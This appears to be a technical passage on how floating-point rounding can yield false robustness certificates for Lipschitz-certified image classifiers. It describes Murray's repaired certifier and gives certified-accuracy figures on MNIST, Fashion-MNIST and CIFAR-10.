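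With the usual 32-bit numbers, Murray found false certificates for all three image networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit numbers, the radii were between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the normal test radii, a search among digital images near the certified test images found no false certificates for these networks.

Someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors about a million times larger while leaving the accuracy almost unchanged. Murray prepared such a version of each network. The search then refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST, 2.5% of those on Fashion-MNIST and 7.9% of those on CIFAR-10. The true figures may be higher, because the search may have missed some false certificates.

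A larger Lipschitz constant would not repair this, because rounding errors do not shrink with the distance between inputs. Murray's certifier instead requires

margin > L·ε + E,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin in exact arithmetic, ε is the radius, and E bounds the effect of rounding on the margin, both at the image and anywhere within the radius. A second version reduces E by measuring a more precise run of the network. The table gives the certified accuracy in per cent at the radii above.

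| Data set | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, smaller E |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the bound on rounding errors grows with the size of the numbers in the network, while the radius stays small. The certifier has to allow for CIFAR-10 inputs whose norm is about 207 times the radius. For a dataset of handwritten characters, the ratio was 35, and a network with the same architecture lost less than one point.

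Certification can account for rounding error and still be fast. Murray runs Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on its rounding error to the result, which reduces the time to compute the CIFAR-10 constants from 19 hours to about 20 seconds.

When the networks themselves ran with 16-bit numbers, Murray's method certified nothing. Brau and colleagues raise the related concern that LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant is only as reliable as the arithmetic of the whole process. Murray tested only fully connected networks, so the experiments do not show that LipNeXt's certificates are false.

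Each of the two repaired certifiers still has one gap. Tobler and colleagues verified their program's code but assumed that the network computes without rounding. Murray accounted for rounding and had a computer check the proofs, but did not verify the Python program that produced the figures.
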